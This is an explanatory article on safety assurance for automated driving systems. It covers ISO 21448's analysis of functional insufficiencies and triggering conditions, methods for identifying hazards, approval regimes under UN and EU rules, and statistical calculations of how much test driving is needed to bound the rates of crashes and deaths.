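# Scenario-based safety assurance standards for automated driving systems

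## What must be shown before a driverless car is approved

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for a sustained period without human supervision. Robotaxis, or driverless cabs, run on such systems. According to an International Energy Agency count reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles in more than two dozen cities.

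Before a car drives itself in public, someone has to show that it is safe enough. This work, usually called safety assurance, consists of the analyses, tests and arguments that give people outside the company reason to trust the car. It is difficult mainly because nobody can list everything that happens in traffic. A developer can test the car in thousands of situations, but others will still occur on the road. Since 2019, standards bodies and governments have issued documents on what developers must show despite this limit.

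### Who drives, and where

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road, so a Level 2 car has no ADS in the sense used here. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, and the person behind the wheel may do something else but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over. If it cannot finish the trip, it brings the car to a state of reduced risk itself, for instance by stopping at the roadside. Level 5 would be Level 4 without limits on place or conditions. In practice, the question of approval arises for Levels 3 and 4. Of these, only Level 4 allows the car to travel with nobody aboard who could drive it.

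The technical name for what the system takes over is the dynamic driving task. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) discussed below, lists five parts of this task: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination.

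The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which an automated driving system is designed to operate. A robotaxi service might operate only on the mapped streets of a single city, below a certain speed and never in snow. These limits reduce the evidence the developer must provide, since there is no need to show that the car can drive safely in snow. However, the developer must show that the car detects when snow begins to fall and responds appropriately.

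### Scenarios, risk and two kinds of checking

A scenario describes how a traffic situation unfolds over time, including the road, the other road users and the conditions. ISO defines it as a sequence of scenes, which are snapshots of the situation. One scene leads to the next through actions and events, such as a traffic light turning green or a tree falling onto the street 50 metres ahead.

A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from how the vehicle behaves. Braking hard for no reason is hazardous even on an empty motorway, where nobody gets hurt, and it can kill when another car is close behind. Scenarios matter to safety because whether a behaviour does harm depends on what surrounds the vehicle.

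Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after all safety measures have been taken. Because residual risk is never zero, the standards require the absence of *unreasonable* risk, which ISO defines by appeal to "valid societal moral concepts". Engineers cannot calculate this, so somebody has to choose an acceptance criterion, the level below which residual risk counts as acceptable. The documents differ on who should choose it. UL, an American standards organisation, sets no acceptable level of risk in UL 4600, its standard for autonomous products. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules set a criterion in June 2026, requiring an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but this is hard to measure.

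Before release, a driverless car goes through verification and validation, which people outside engineering often confuse. Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements. For example, if the car is required to stop for an adult who steps out 40 metres ahead in daylight, a test with a dummy on a track will show whether it does. Validation checks whether the car is safe enough on the roads where it will run, including in situations that no requirement covers. The developer sets a validation target, such as a given number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, and argues that a car which reaches the target also meets the acceptance criterion. A system can pass every verification test and still fail validation if its requirements are incomplete.

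Much of what follows concerns learned components, the parts of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The most common example is the perception network, which uses camera images or other sensor data to identify objects such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Nobody can predict what a trained network will do by reading its millions of numerical weights, the way an engineer can by reading a written rule.

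### Why ISO 26262 was not enough

Carmakers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262. Its first edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), covered systems such as brakes and adaptive cruise control. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers identify how the vehicle could harm people if a function failed, then set a safety goal for each hazard, such as that the steering must never turn by itself. They then follow detailed requirements to prevent both random hardware failures, such as a chip dying, and systematic failures, such as a programming error present in every copy, from violating the goal.

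A fault is a departure from a part's intended function, so looking for faults requires a written specification of that function and the assumption that it is safe. ISO 26262 makes this assumption explicitly and deals with deviations from the intended function.

ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A trained network can make this mistake even when the chip is sound, the code runs as written, and the network computes exactly the function it learned in training, so an engineer looking for a malfunction would find nothing to repair.

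Writing a better specification helps less than one would hope, because nobody can fully define "pedestrian". An adult walking along a pavement is easy to describe, but the definition must also include a child half hidden by a van, a woman pushing a bicycle, a man lying in the road and a person in a carnival costume, while excluding a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Developers therefore train networks on labelled examples, which serve as the specification. A network that misses the man lying in the road may not violate any written requirement.

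ISO 21448 defines the missing terms. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is the part of the scenario that turns this shortcoming into hazardous behaviour, in this case whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies can be considered a kind of systematic fault, so the distinction is partly one of terminology. The remedies still differ, however. Adding a second computer protects against a breakdown of the first, but if both run the same network on the same image, they will misread the sign in the same way.

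The new edition of ISO 26262 will probably still leave it to other documents to cover how well a car drives when everything works. According to the catalogue entry for the draft of Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), the scope still excludes "the nominal performance" of electronic systems. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 14 October 2026.

Whether ISO 21448 closes the gap for driverless cars is less settled. ISO extended the 2022 edition to all levels of driving automation. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) nevertheless says that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, and turns to UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 for the rest. These positions are compatible, because a standard can apply to a Level 4 car without covering everything the car needs.

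### The main documents

ISO first issued *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard. It ran to 54 pages, and the full standard that replaced it in 2022 has 181. Later ISO documents have narrower subjects. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers learned components, with a focus on machine learning. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers design, testing and the period after release for Levels 3 and 4. The ISO 34501 to 34505 series covers test scenarios. The binding rules come from the European Commission and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva.

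| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011; second edition 2018; third in draft | ISO | Voluntary | Does the car stay safe when its electronics or software malfunction? |
| ISO/PAS 21448, then ISO 21448 | January 2019; June 2022 | ISO | Voluntary | Is the car safe when nothing has malfunctioned? |
| UL 4600 | April 2020; March 2022; March 2023 | UL | Voluntary | Does the developer's argument for safety deal with every topic it should? |
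| ISO 34501 to 34505 | From 2022 | ISO | Voluntary | How should developers describe scenarios and evaluate a system with them? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | ISO | Voluntary | What should a developer show about the AI in the vehicle? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | ISO | Voluntary | How do design, testing and monitoring fit together for Levels 3 and 4? |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force January 2021 | UN World Forum | Binding on the states that apply it | May a car that keeps its own lane on motorways be approved? |
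| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | August 2022 | European Commission | Binding in the EU | May the ADS of a fully automated vehicle receive EU approval? |
| UN Regulation 185 | Vote June 2026; not yet in force | UN World Forum | Will bind the states that apply it | May a vehicle with an ADS receive an approval that other states recognise? |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Vote June 2026 | UN World Forum | Takes effect through national law | What should national law require of an ADS? |

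Several of these texts will soon change. The catalogue entries for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are marked "to be revised". The third edition of UL 4600, still the latest in mid-2026, added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

Regulation 185 will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the states object. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives them six months from 30 July 2026 to do so. UN News expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the June vote, but the treaty notice is the document with legal effect.

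### Standards, rules and two routes to market

A voluntary standard does not bind anyone by itself. A company follows ISO 21448 because its customers' contracts require it, because a court may ask whether it did, or because its engineers find the method useful. A binding rule is law, so a manufacturer cannot legally sell a vehicle that does not comply. Such a rule may require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and the standards offer methods for showing this.

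Countries apply binding rules to manufacturers in different ways. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and its certificate covers every car built to that type. According to the European Commission (2025), the EU's framework law includes UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. Under self-certification, which the United States and Canada use, the manufacturer itself declares that the vehicle meets national standards and starts selling it. The authority checks afterwards and can order a recall.

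This split explains why the World Forum voted twice in June 2026 on the same technical requirements. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, in which a type approval from one state gives access to the markets of the others. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition. Membership does not match this split exactly, since Australia is a party to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals.

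Mutual recognition makes other countries rely heavily on the authority that first grants approval. At a preparatory meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Other countries could therefore accept an approval based on a weak assessment. The weakness of self-certification is that no official has to look at the evidence before the first sale, so more depends on what happens on the road afterwards.

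### The kinds of evidence

The developer can draw on the same kinds of evidence whichever route applies. The first is design analysis, which looks for functional insufficiencies before they cause harm. Statistics from test driving can bound how often harm occurs, including harm that nobody foresaw. A safety case organizes claims and evidence into one argument that critics can challenge. Scenario databases supply situations to test against, and simulation runs far more variants of them than any test track could. Learned components need separate tests. The approval authority then adds its own assessment, with audits and tests that the developer does not control. Once the cars are in service, crash records show how they compare with human drivers, and reports on single failures show what the earlier work missed. It is harder to say how much of this could serve for a general learning agent, a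 trained AI system that acts across many tasks without a fixed operational design domain, because so much of the evidence depends on knowing where the car will drive.

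## Evidence from analysing the design: ISO 21448

Design analysis can begin before there is a car to test. Engineers study the specification, the architecture and the roads where the car will run to work out when a system without any fault would still do something dangerous. The main guide to this work is ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard excludes cyberattacks. It also excludes functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, for example by a driver who thinks the system is on when it is off.

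### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether its developers have identified them. The examples in the table come from a hypothetical motorway driving system that has to brake for stationary trailers in its lane.

| | The system behaves hazardously | The system behaves safely |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have identified the scenario | Area 2: the camera loses a trailer in low sun, and a test has revealed this | Area 1: the car brakes for a trailer under a grey sky, and tests confirm it |
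| Developers have not identified the scenario | Area 3: the car would drive into a polished tank trailer that mirrors the road, and nobody has thought of one | Area 4: the car would brake for a trailer carrying a boat, and nobody has thought of one |

Unknown hazardous scenarios belong to Area 3. Even a careful team can miss one, because it may never have thought of polished tanks, or may have tested low sun and stationary trailers separately but never together.

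Developers are supposed to shrink both hazardous areas. They can change the car until it handles a known hazardous scenario safely, but they must first discover an unknown one. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 (unknown hazardous) to Area 2 (known hazardous), so Area 2 can grow even when the work is going well. They don't have to eliminate Area 3 entirely. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a standards body's summary of a committee draft, describes the goal as proving that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter further unsafe ones.

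### From low sun to a collision

Suppose the car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, towards a stationary trailer with the low sun behind it. The car's camera network normally detects a trailer like this at 150 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop. In the glare, the network first detects the trailer at 50 metres. The car brakes at once but still hits the trailer at about 62 km/h.

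In ISO 21448's terms, the triggering condition in this accident is the low sun behind the trailer. It activates a functional insufficiency, the network's poor detection in glare. This is a performance insufficiency, meaning a limit on what the technology can do. If the developer had instead specified a detection range too short for motorway speeds, the same crash would have come from an insufficiency of specification. The network's failure to detect the trailer is an "output insufficiency", a term that *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) takes from the standard.

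The hazardous behaviour is what the whole vehicle does, in this case driving on without braking. It becomes a hazardous event when it happens where it can hurt someone, here with a trailer blocking the lane. The harm is injury to the people in the car, which they may still escape if the driver towing the trailer pulls away in time.

ISO 21448 uses the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it, as Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They propose defining it as a concrete action of the vehicle that is visible from outside as movement and leads to at least one hazard. Under this definition, a wrong command inside the computer is not by itself hazardous behaviour.

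Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, refine the chain by sorting the conditions of a scenario. Some affect what the sensors receive, some affect whether the behaviour does harm, and some do both. The trailer does both, because the camera has to see it and the car can hit it. Its colour affects only the camera image. Road friction has a large effect on the crash and none on the image. An engineer therefore has to consider the trailer's colour when looking for the cause of a failure to brake, but can ignore it when assessing how bad the failure would be.

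They also object that ISO's model does not represent errors that build up over time. If the camera takes 20 images a second, the car travels 1.5 metres for each image in which the network misses the trailer. The car in the example has 75 metres to spare, so the network can miss the trailer for 2.5 seconds, or 50 images in a row, before a collision becomes unavoidable. Two networks that miss the same share of images can differ greatly in safety, depending on whether the misses are scattered or come in one long run. Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backwards from the vehicle's hazardous behaviour to the patterns of error that would produce it, and then limit how often each pattern may occur. A developer can apply this method to a learned component without understanding its weights, but someone still has to measure how often the patterns occur on real roads.

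### The clauses in order

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the required work, which is set out in Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard. Under Clause 5, the developer writes down what the system should do, where, and with which sensors and algorithms. For the motorway system, this would include its top speed and the distance at which it must detect a stationary vehicle.

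In Clause 6, engineers identify hazards without yet looking for their causes. They list what the vehicle might do wrong, such as failing to brake or braking for no reason, and must not limit the list to behaviour within the operational design domain. They may drop a behaviour if each hazard it creates is either harmless or generally controllable by the people involved. Failing to brake for a trailer on a motorway clearly stays on the list.

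The developer also sets the acceptance criterion under Clause 6. In ISO's worked example, an emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues note that this criterion is strict because not every needless braking leads to a crash, but lenient because the system cannot prevent all the rear-end collisions that humans cause.

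Under Clause 7, a team looks for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause hazardous behaviour. Both are initially labelled "potential". For example, the team may suspect that glare weakens the camera, but under ISO's definition this is a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The team then judges whether the system's response is acceptable. If it is not, they modify the system under Clause 8, update the specification and start again from Clause 5.

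Once analysis suggests the design is acceptable, the team plans its verification and validation under Clause 9, and must justify its choice of methods and set a target for each. Clause 10 covers the known scenarios. Engineers check sensing, planning and actuation separately before they test the integrated system, and the trailer in low sun becomes a test case.

Developers cannot write test cases for scenarios they have not identified, so for Clause 11, which covers unknown scenarios, ISO recommends exploring real traffic and running long tests with a fleet. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes how developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and rely on statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. ISO therefore does not accept design analysis alone as evidence about Area 3.

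Under Clause 12, the developer reviews the results, argues that the residual risk is acceptable and recommends for or against release. Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, requires the developer to monitor cars already in use and check, among other things, whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. If one of these cars narrowly missed a polished tank trailer, the engineers would learn of the scenario through this monitoring.

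The standard is less specific about how to do this. Czarnecki and Kuwajima complain that it recommends analysing the architecture for insufficiencies but gives no concrete method. ASAM calls it crucial to combine simulation with proving grounds and real driving, but found no details in the committee draft on how to do so.

### Changing the car, restricting it or handing over

One remedy in Clause 8 is to modify the system, for example by adding a radar, which does not need light, or by training the network on more images with glare. This keeps the service running in low sun, but it also changes the system, so earlier results may no longer hold.

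Functional restriction keeps the car out of situations where the weakness matters, without fixing the weakness itself. If the network detects the trailer only at 50 metres, a car travelling at 80 km/h can still stop in about 41 metres. Capping the car at that speed in low sun would therefore prevent this crash, but would make the car slower than the traffic around it. The developer could also exclude low sun from the operational design domain, but then the car could not drive on many clear mornings and evenings.

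The third option is to hand over authority, as a Level 3 car does when it prompts the driver. If the driver has ten seconds to respond, the car travels 300 metres first, twice the distance at which the camera detects a trailer in good light. The prompt therefore has to come when the glare begins, long before a trailer is in view. A Level 4 car would have to stop by itself, and vehicles behind it would then approach a stationary car in low sun.

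A speed cap and a handover both depend on the car recognising glare, just as a ban on driving in snow depends on the car recognising snow. Recognising glare is probably easier than seeing trailers in it, but separate evidence is needed that the car can do so.

### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO 21448 lists many methods for the search under Clause 7, some of them decades old. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to possible causes, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a part that fails and works forward to the consequences. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to an intended behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do this with braking for a stationary vehicle and identify braking that is interrupted, too weak or too hard.

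System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which ISO 21448 covers in part of an annex, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers draw the system as a network of controllers, actuators and sensors, with commands running one way and feedback the other. For each command, they consider what happens if the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. These errors can occur even when no part is broken, which makes the method attractive for SOTIF. The robotaxi company Waymo uses STPA alongside older methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes STPA as important for complex systems because it may reveal dangerous interactions that the other methods miss.

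Graubohm and colleagues applied STPA to a Level 4 vehicle, looking only at the hazard of the car coming too close to a pedestrian. They began with two hazardous behaviours, not stopping for a pedestrian in the car's lane and leaving the lane towards a pedestrian nearby. They derived 14 unsafe commands from these behaviours and set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote human operator. From the other 12 they developed 103 loss scenarios, short accounts of how a command could go wrong and injure someone. In one scenario, the motion controller gives no braking command because the car estimates its own movement badly.

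Only 55 of the 103 scenarios had causes that fell under SOTIF. The team excluded the others, most of which came from defects in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. They linked the 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun that dazzles the sensors. Some conditions could explain more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers. A developer who discovers one new trigger may therefore have to reconsider a large part of the analysis, so ISO is sensible to insist on traceable records.

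The team chose the 18 conditions to cover the main dimensions of the problem and did not claim to have found them all. STPA gave them a list of places where the system could go wrong, but they had to supply conditions such as sun, rain and dirt from their own knowledge. The hazard also had to come from outside STPA. Graubohm and colleagues stress that STPA contributes little to identifying hazards, and that several publications wrongly suggest otherwise. If the analysts overlook a hazardous behaviour at the start, they will also miss the commands and triggers behind it.

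Graubohm and colleagues defend STPA against critics who have called it an invitation to random brainstorming. They argue that it is more systematic than that because each search starts from a specific unsafe command and does not depend only on what one expert remembers. This seems right, but their 103 scenarios came from one hazard, and they concede that it is still an open question how to scale up such an analysis or adequately check its thoroughness.

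ISO 21448 mainly describes an analysis that starts from known causes and works out their effects on the vehicle. Engineers who work this way are less likely to overlook a hazardous behaviour, because they derive it step by step. But they have to know the triggering conditions beforehand, so they are unlikely to discover new ones.

### What different methods find

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) best illustrates how the methods complement each other. Conrad and Schildbach studied a trajectory planner for German motorways. Twenty times a second, the planner receives a new picture of the traffic and calculates the car's path for the next six seconds. They judged ten of ISO's general methods relevant and applied six, along with some that ISO recommends specifically for planners.

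An analysis of the operational design domain and its use cases found several situations that the planner could not handle. In a traffic jam, for example, German drivers move aside to form a lane for ambulances, which the design did not provide for. Another was an obstacle just beyond the planner's six-second horizon. At its braking limit of 10 metres per second squared, the car loses 216 km/h in six seconds, which is more than enough to stop. But the domain also includes roads so slippery that, by the same arithmetic, the car would lose only about 32 km/h. On such a road, the car can approach a stationary queue too fast to stop within the stretch the planner has planned.

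Conrad and Schildbach found different problems with other methods. They saw from the architecture that the planner and the controller that carries out its plans could work against each other after a gust of wind on a bridge and make the car sway. They saw from the algorithm that each car in a line could brake harder than the one in front. Three of the analyses led to the same insufficiency, a planner that finds no permissible path.

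The same two people applied every method to the same planner, so the study cannot show which method is best, but it does show that stopping after the first would have left gaps. A more important limit is that they assumed the planner receives complete and correct information about its surroundings, so their analysis could not include a trailer that the camera misses in low sun. ISO 21448 permits a supplier to analyse a component this way if the carmaker later checks the assumptions in the whole vehicle, but scenarios can easily stay unknown if each company thinks the other has covered them.

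In a small direct comparison, two engineers analysed the same forward collision avoidance system, one with STPA and the other with FMEA. The STPA engineer found 22 hazards and the FMEA engineer found 21. They had 13 in common, so of the 30 distinct hazards, the STPA engineer missed 8 and the FMEA engineer missed 9. With only one person per method, the difference may come from the people as much as from the methods. Nobody knows how many hazards both engineers missed, because no complete list exists.

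In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2021) compared the four methods on an automatic emergency braking system. They used a theory of why people accept a technology to evaluate how applicable the methods are to autonomous vehicles, and discussed combining them. Their evaluation is useful for a team choosing a method, but an applicable method can still miss many hazards.

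All these methods depend heavily on what the analysts already know. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) argues that existing approaches do little to identify and confirm new scenario factors, and treats discovering them as a separate task. This matters most for learned components. An expert can guess that glare will confuse a camera-based neural network, because glare also confuses people, but introspection will not help the expert find the conditions that confuse only the network.

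### Weak points of the four areas

Whether a scenario counts as known depends on the team. Conrad and Schildbach, who work in Germany, thought of the lane for ambulances. A team that had never driven there might well have missed it, leaving the scenario in Area 3.

The result also depends on how finely the team describes scenarios. ISO 21448 suggests distinguishing rain, sleet, falling snow, accumulated snow, hail and fog, among other conditions. Graubohm and colleagues, who only wanted to try out the method, used rainfall, wet roads, dirty roads and dirty vehicles. A team whose vocabulary includes "daylight" but not the height of the sun might test a stationary trailer at noon, see the car stop, and file "stationary trailer, daylight" under Area 1. The hazardous case in low sun would then be included in a scenario marked as known and safe. This is worse than an acknowledged gap, because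 nobody would have a reason to examine that scenario again.

One can reply that "known" was meant to be relative to what a developer knows at the time. In its 2021 draft, ISO noted that an insufficiency of specification can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", and a developer can only work with what its own people know at that point. This is a good answer within one company, provided that the company keeps honest records. It is less helpful to an authority comparing two companies, because the one with the longer list of known hazardous scenarios may have the worse car or may have searched more thoroughly.

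The areas also have no measured size. ISO draws them as regions in a diagram and explains that their size represents the number of scenarios, not the risk, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes. Even that number is unclear, because a trailer at 50 metres and a trailer at 51 metres could be one scenario or two. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, finds no method or metric in the standard for determining the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. ISO instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk.

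As defenders can point out, the decision to release a car rests on that risk, not on the diagram. A thousand scenarios that each occur once in a century may matter less than one that occurs every winter. Developers should therefore accept that shrinking Area 3 is not by itself evidence of safety. A team that has found 500 new hazardous scenarios knows that Area 3 contains 500 fewer, but not whether 50 or 50,000 remain, or how often cars will meet them.

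A change to the system can also move scenarios from one area to another. If the developer adds a radar to deal with the trailer in low sun, the radar could mistake a metal sign gantry for an obstacle, making the car brake needlessly where it used to drive safely. The effect is harder to contain with a learned component, because training the network on images with glare alters weights it also uses for every other image.

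ISO 21448 requires the developer to return to Clause 5 after every modification. Rerunning the known scenarios will show which of them have become hazardous, but not whether a scenario that nobody has identified has also become hazardous. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) suggests using updated probabilities to measure what has improved since the last version. This is better than starting from nothing, but the model includes only the factors someone has put into it.

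*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a more basic criticism. It grants that ISO expects developers to work by trial and revision, but objects that the standard still assumes they can produce a complete enough specification before deployment. In the standard's defence, a complete enough specification can still have gaps, and ISO includes tests for unknown scenarios and monitoring after release because it expects the analysis to miss some. But the developer has to decide on release before most of the driving has taken place, and needs an estimate of how often the remaining gaps will cause harm to make that decision.

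## Evidence from statistics: how much driving bounds the unknown

Test driving can provide an estimate of the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, which design analysis cannot. A fleet in real traffic meets scenarios about as often as they occur, including those nobody has thought of. If a car would drive into a polished tank trailer, that weakness adds to its failure rate whether or not an engineer has predicted it. Driving is therefore the most direct evidence about unknown hazardous scenarios. However, serious accidents are very rare per mile, so a fleet must drive enormous distances to show that their rate is low enough.

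### Miles without a death

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of R per mile, and nothing that happens in one mile affects the next. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − R, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−Rn) when R is very small.

A developer wants to claim, with confidence C, that the rate is no higher than R. The test has to be so long that a car with exactly this rate would have only a 1 − C chance of finishing without a death. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the failure-free distance:

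n = −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car has to cover three times the average distance between deaths.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this calculation to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

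The 95% means that a car exactly at the limit would pass such a test only one time in twenty; it is not the probability that the car is safe. Cars safer than the limit often fail too. By the same formula, a car twice as safe as human drivers has a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated distances for cars that have some accidents during the test. The figures below are in miles and assume 95% confidence.

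| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no event in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

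Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. Tests for crashes and injuries are much more feasible than tests for deaths, but a low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only if the car's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. The human death rate also changes over time, so a car that matched the 1994 American rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles would have been well above the national rate by 2013.

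Fleets have grown since the report. At RAND's pace, 8,000 cars, about the number of robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, would cover 275 million miles in eight weeks. But those cars belong to several companies and already carry passengers, so their miles are evidence gathered after release. The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later, and a larger fleet does not make them more alike. Eight weeks of summer driving, for example, would include no snow and little of the low sun typical of winter.

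### After a death or an update

Suppose one person dies during the 275 million miles. A car exactly at the limit would have a 20% chance of finishing with at most one death, so confidence in the original claim falls from 95% to 80%. To keep 95% confidence, the developer would have to weaken the claim to about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. A test planned from the start to allow for one death would have needed 435 million miles.

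Betschinske and colleagues point out that continuing to drive after a failure until the car reaches 435 million breaks the statistical guarantee, because it gives a bad car a second chance. A car exactly at the limit would pass this extended test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. In a strict failure-free test, the developer has to start again from zero, and may have to modify the car first.

A software update causes a similar problem even if nobody has been hurt. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the same version of the software. If a fleet of 8,000 cars received an update every week, each version would collect about 34 million miles at the pace RAND assumed, an eighth of the miles it needs.

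One way to use miles driven by earlier versions is to project the trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, did this with 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Such projections help a company plan its testing, but they are weak evidence for safety because one bad update can reverse the trend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety decisions on them. They suggest a model that includes the rates before and after a change, and whatever the assessor can justify about how the two are related. Some of the old evidence then applies to the new version, but only if there are good grounds to think the new version is no worse.

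### From acceptance criterion to validation target

ISO 21448 uses the same formula to turn an acceptance criterion into a validation target. Its emergency braking example uses human rear-end collisions as the benchmark for needless braking. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles cover in a year by the number of these collisions. ISO suggests a high estimate for the distance and a low one for the collisions, which raises the distance per collision and makes the criterion stricter. The developer can tighten it further with a safety factor.

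Suppose a country's vehicles cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 250,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 2 million kilometres. The limit for needless braking by the system is then once every 2 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, test cars have to drive 6 million kilometres without braking needlessly. For 99% confidence, they have to drive 9.2 million.

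Because ISO does not prescribe a confidence level, two companies can adopt the same acceptance criterion and do very different amounts of testing. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in ISO's example at 67%, which would reduce the target to 2.2 million kilometres. At that level, a system exactly at the limit would have a one-in-three chance of passing.

The calculation assumes that needless braking events follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. The developer must also argue that the test routes cover the relevant scenarios. If the routes leave out the motorway bridges that the system wrongly detects as obstacles, the test cars can reach the target while the system remains unsafe.

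For driverless cars, the harm to rule out includes deaths, which makes the required test distance infeasible. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 nevertheless suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. By the failure-free formula, that much driving is too little to support a claim about deaths, so the claim also needs other evidence.

### Attempts to shorten the distance

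Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance for tests of this kind. The simplest is to take into account that most needless brakings hurt nobody. If a car is close behind in one in ten needless brakings, and its driver fails to react in time in one in ten of those cases, then only one needless braking in a hundred causes a collision. The system may then brake needlessly a hundred times as often as it could if every needless braking caused a collision, and the required distance falls by the same factor. However, these proportions can depend on the system. An ADS that drives slowly might attract tailgaters, and figures from human traffic would then understate the risk.

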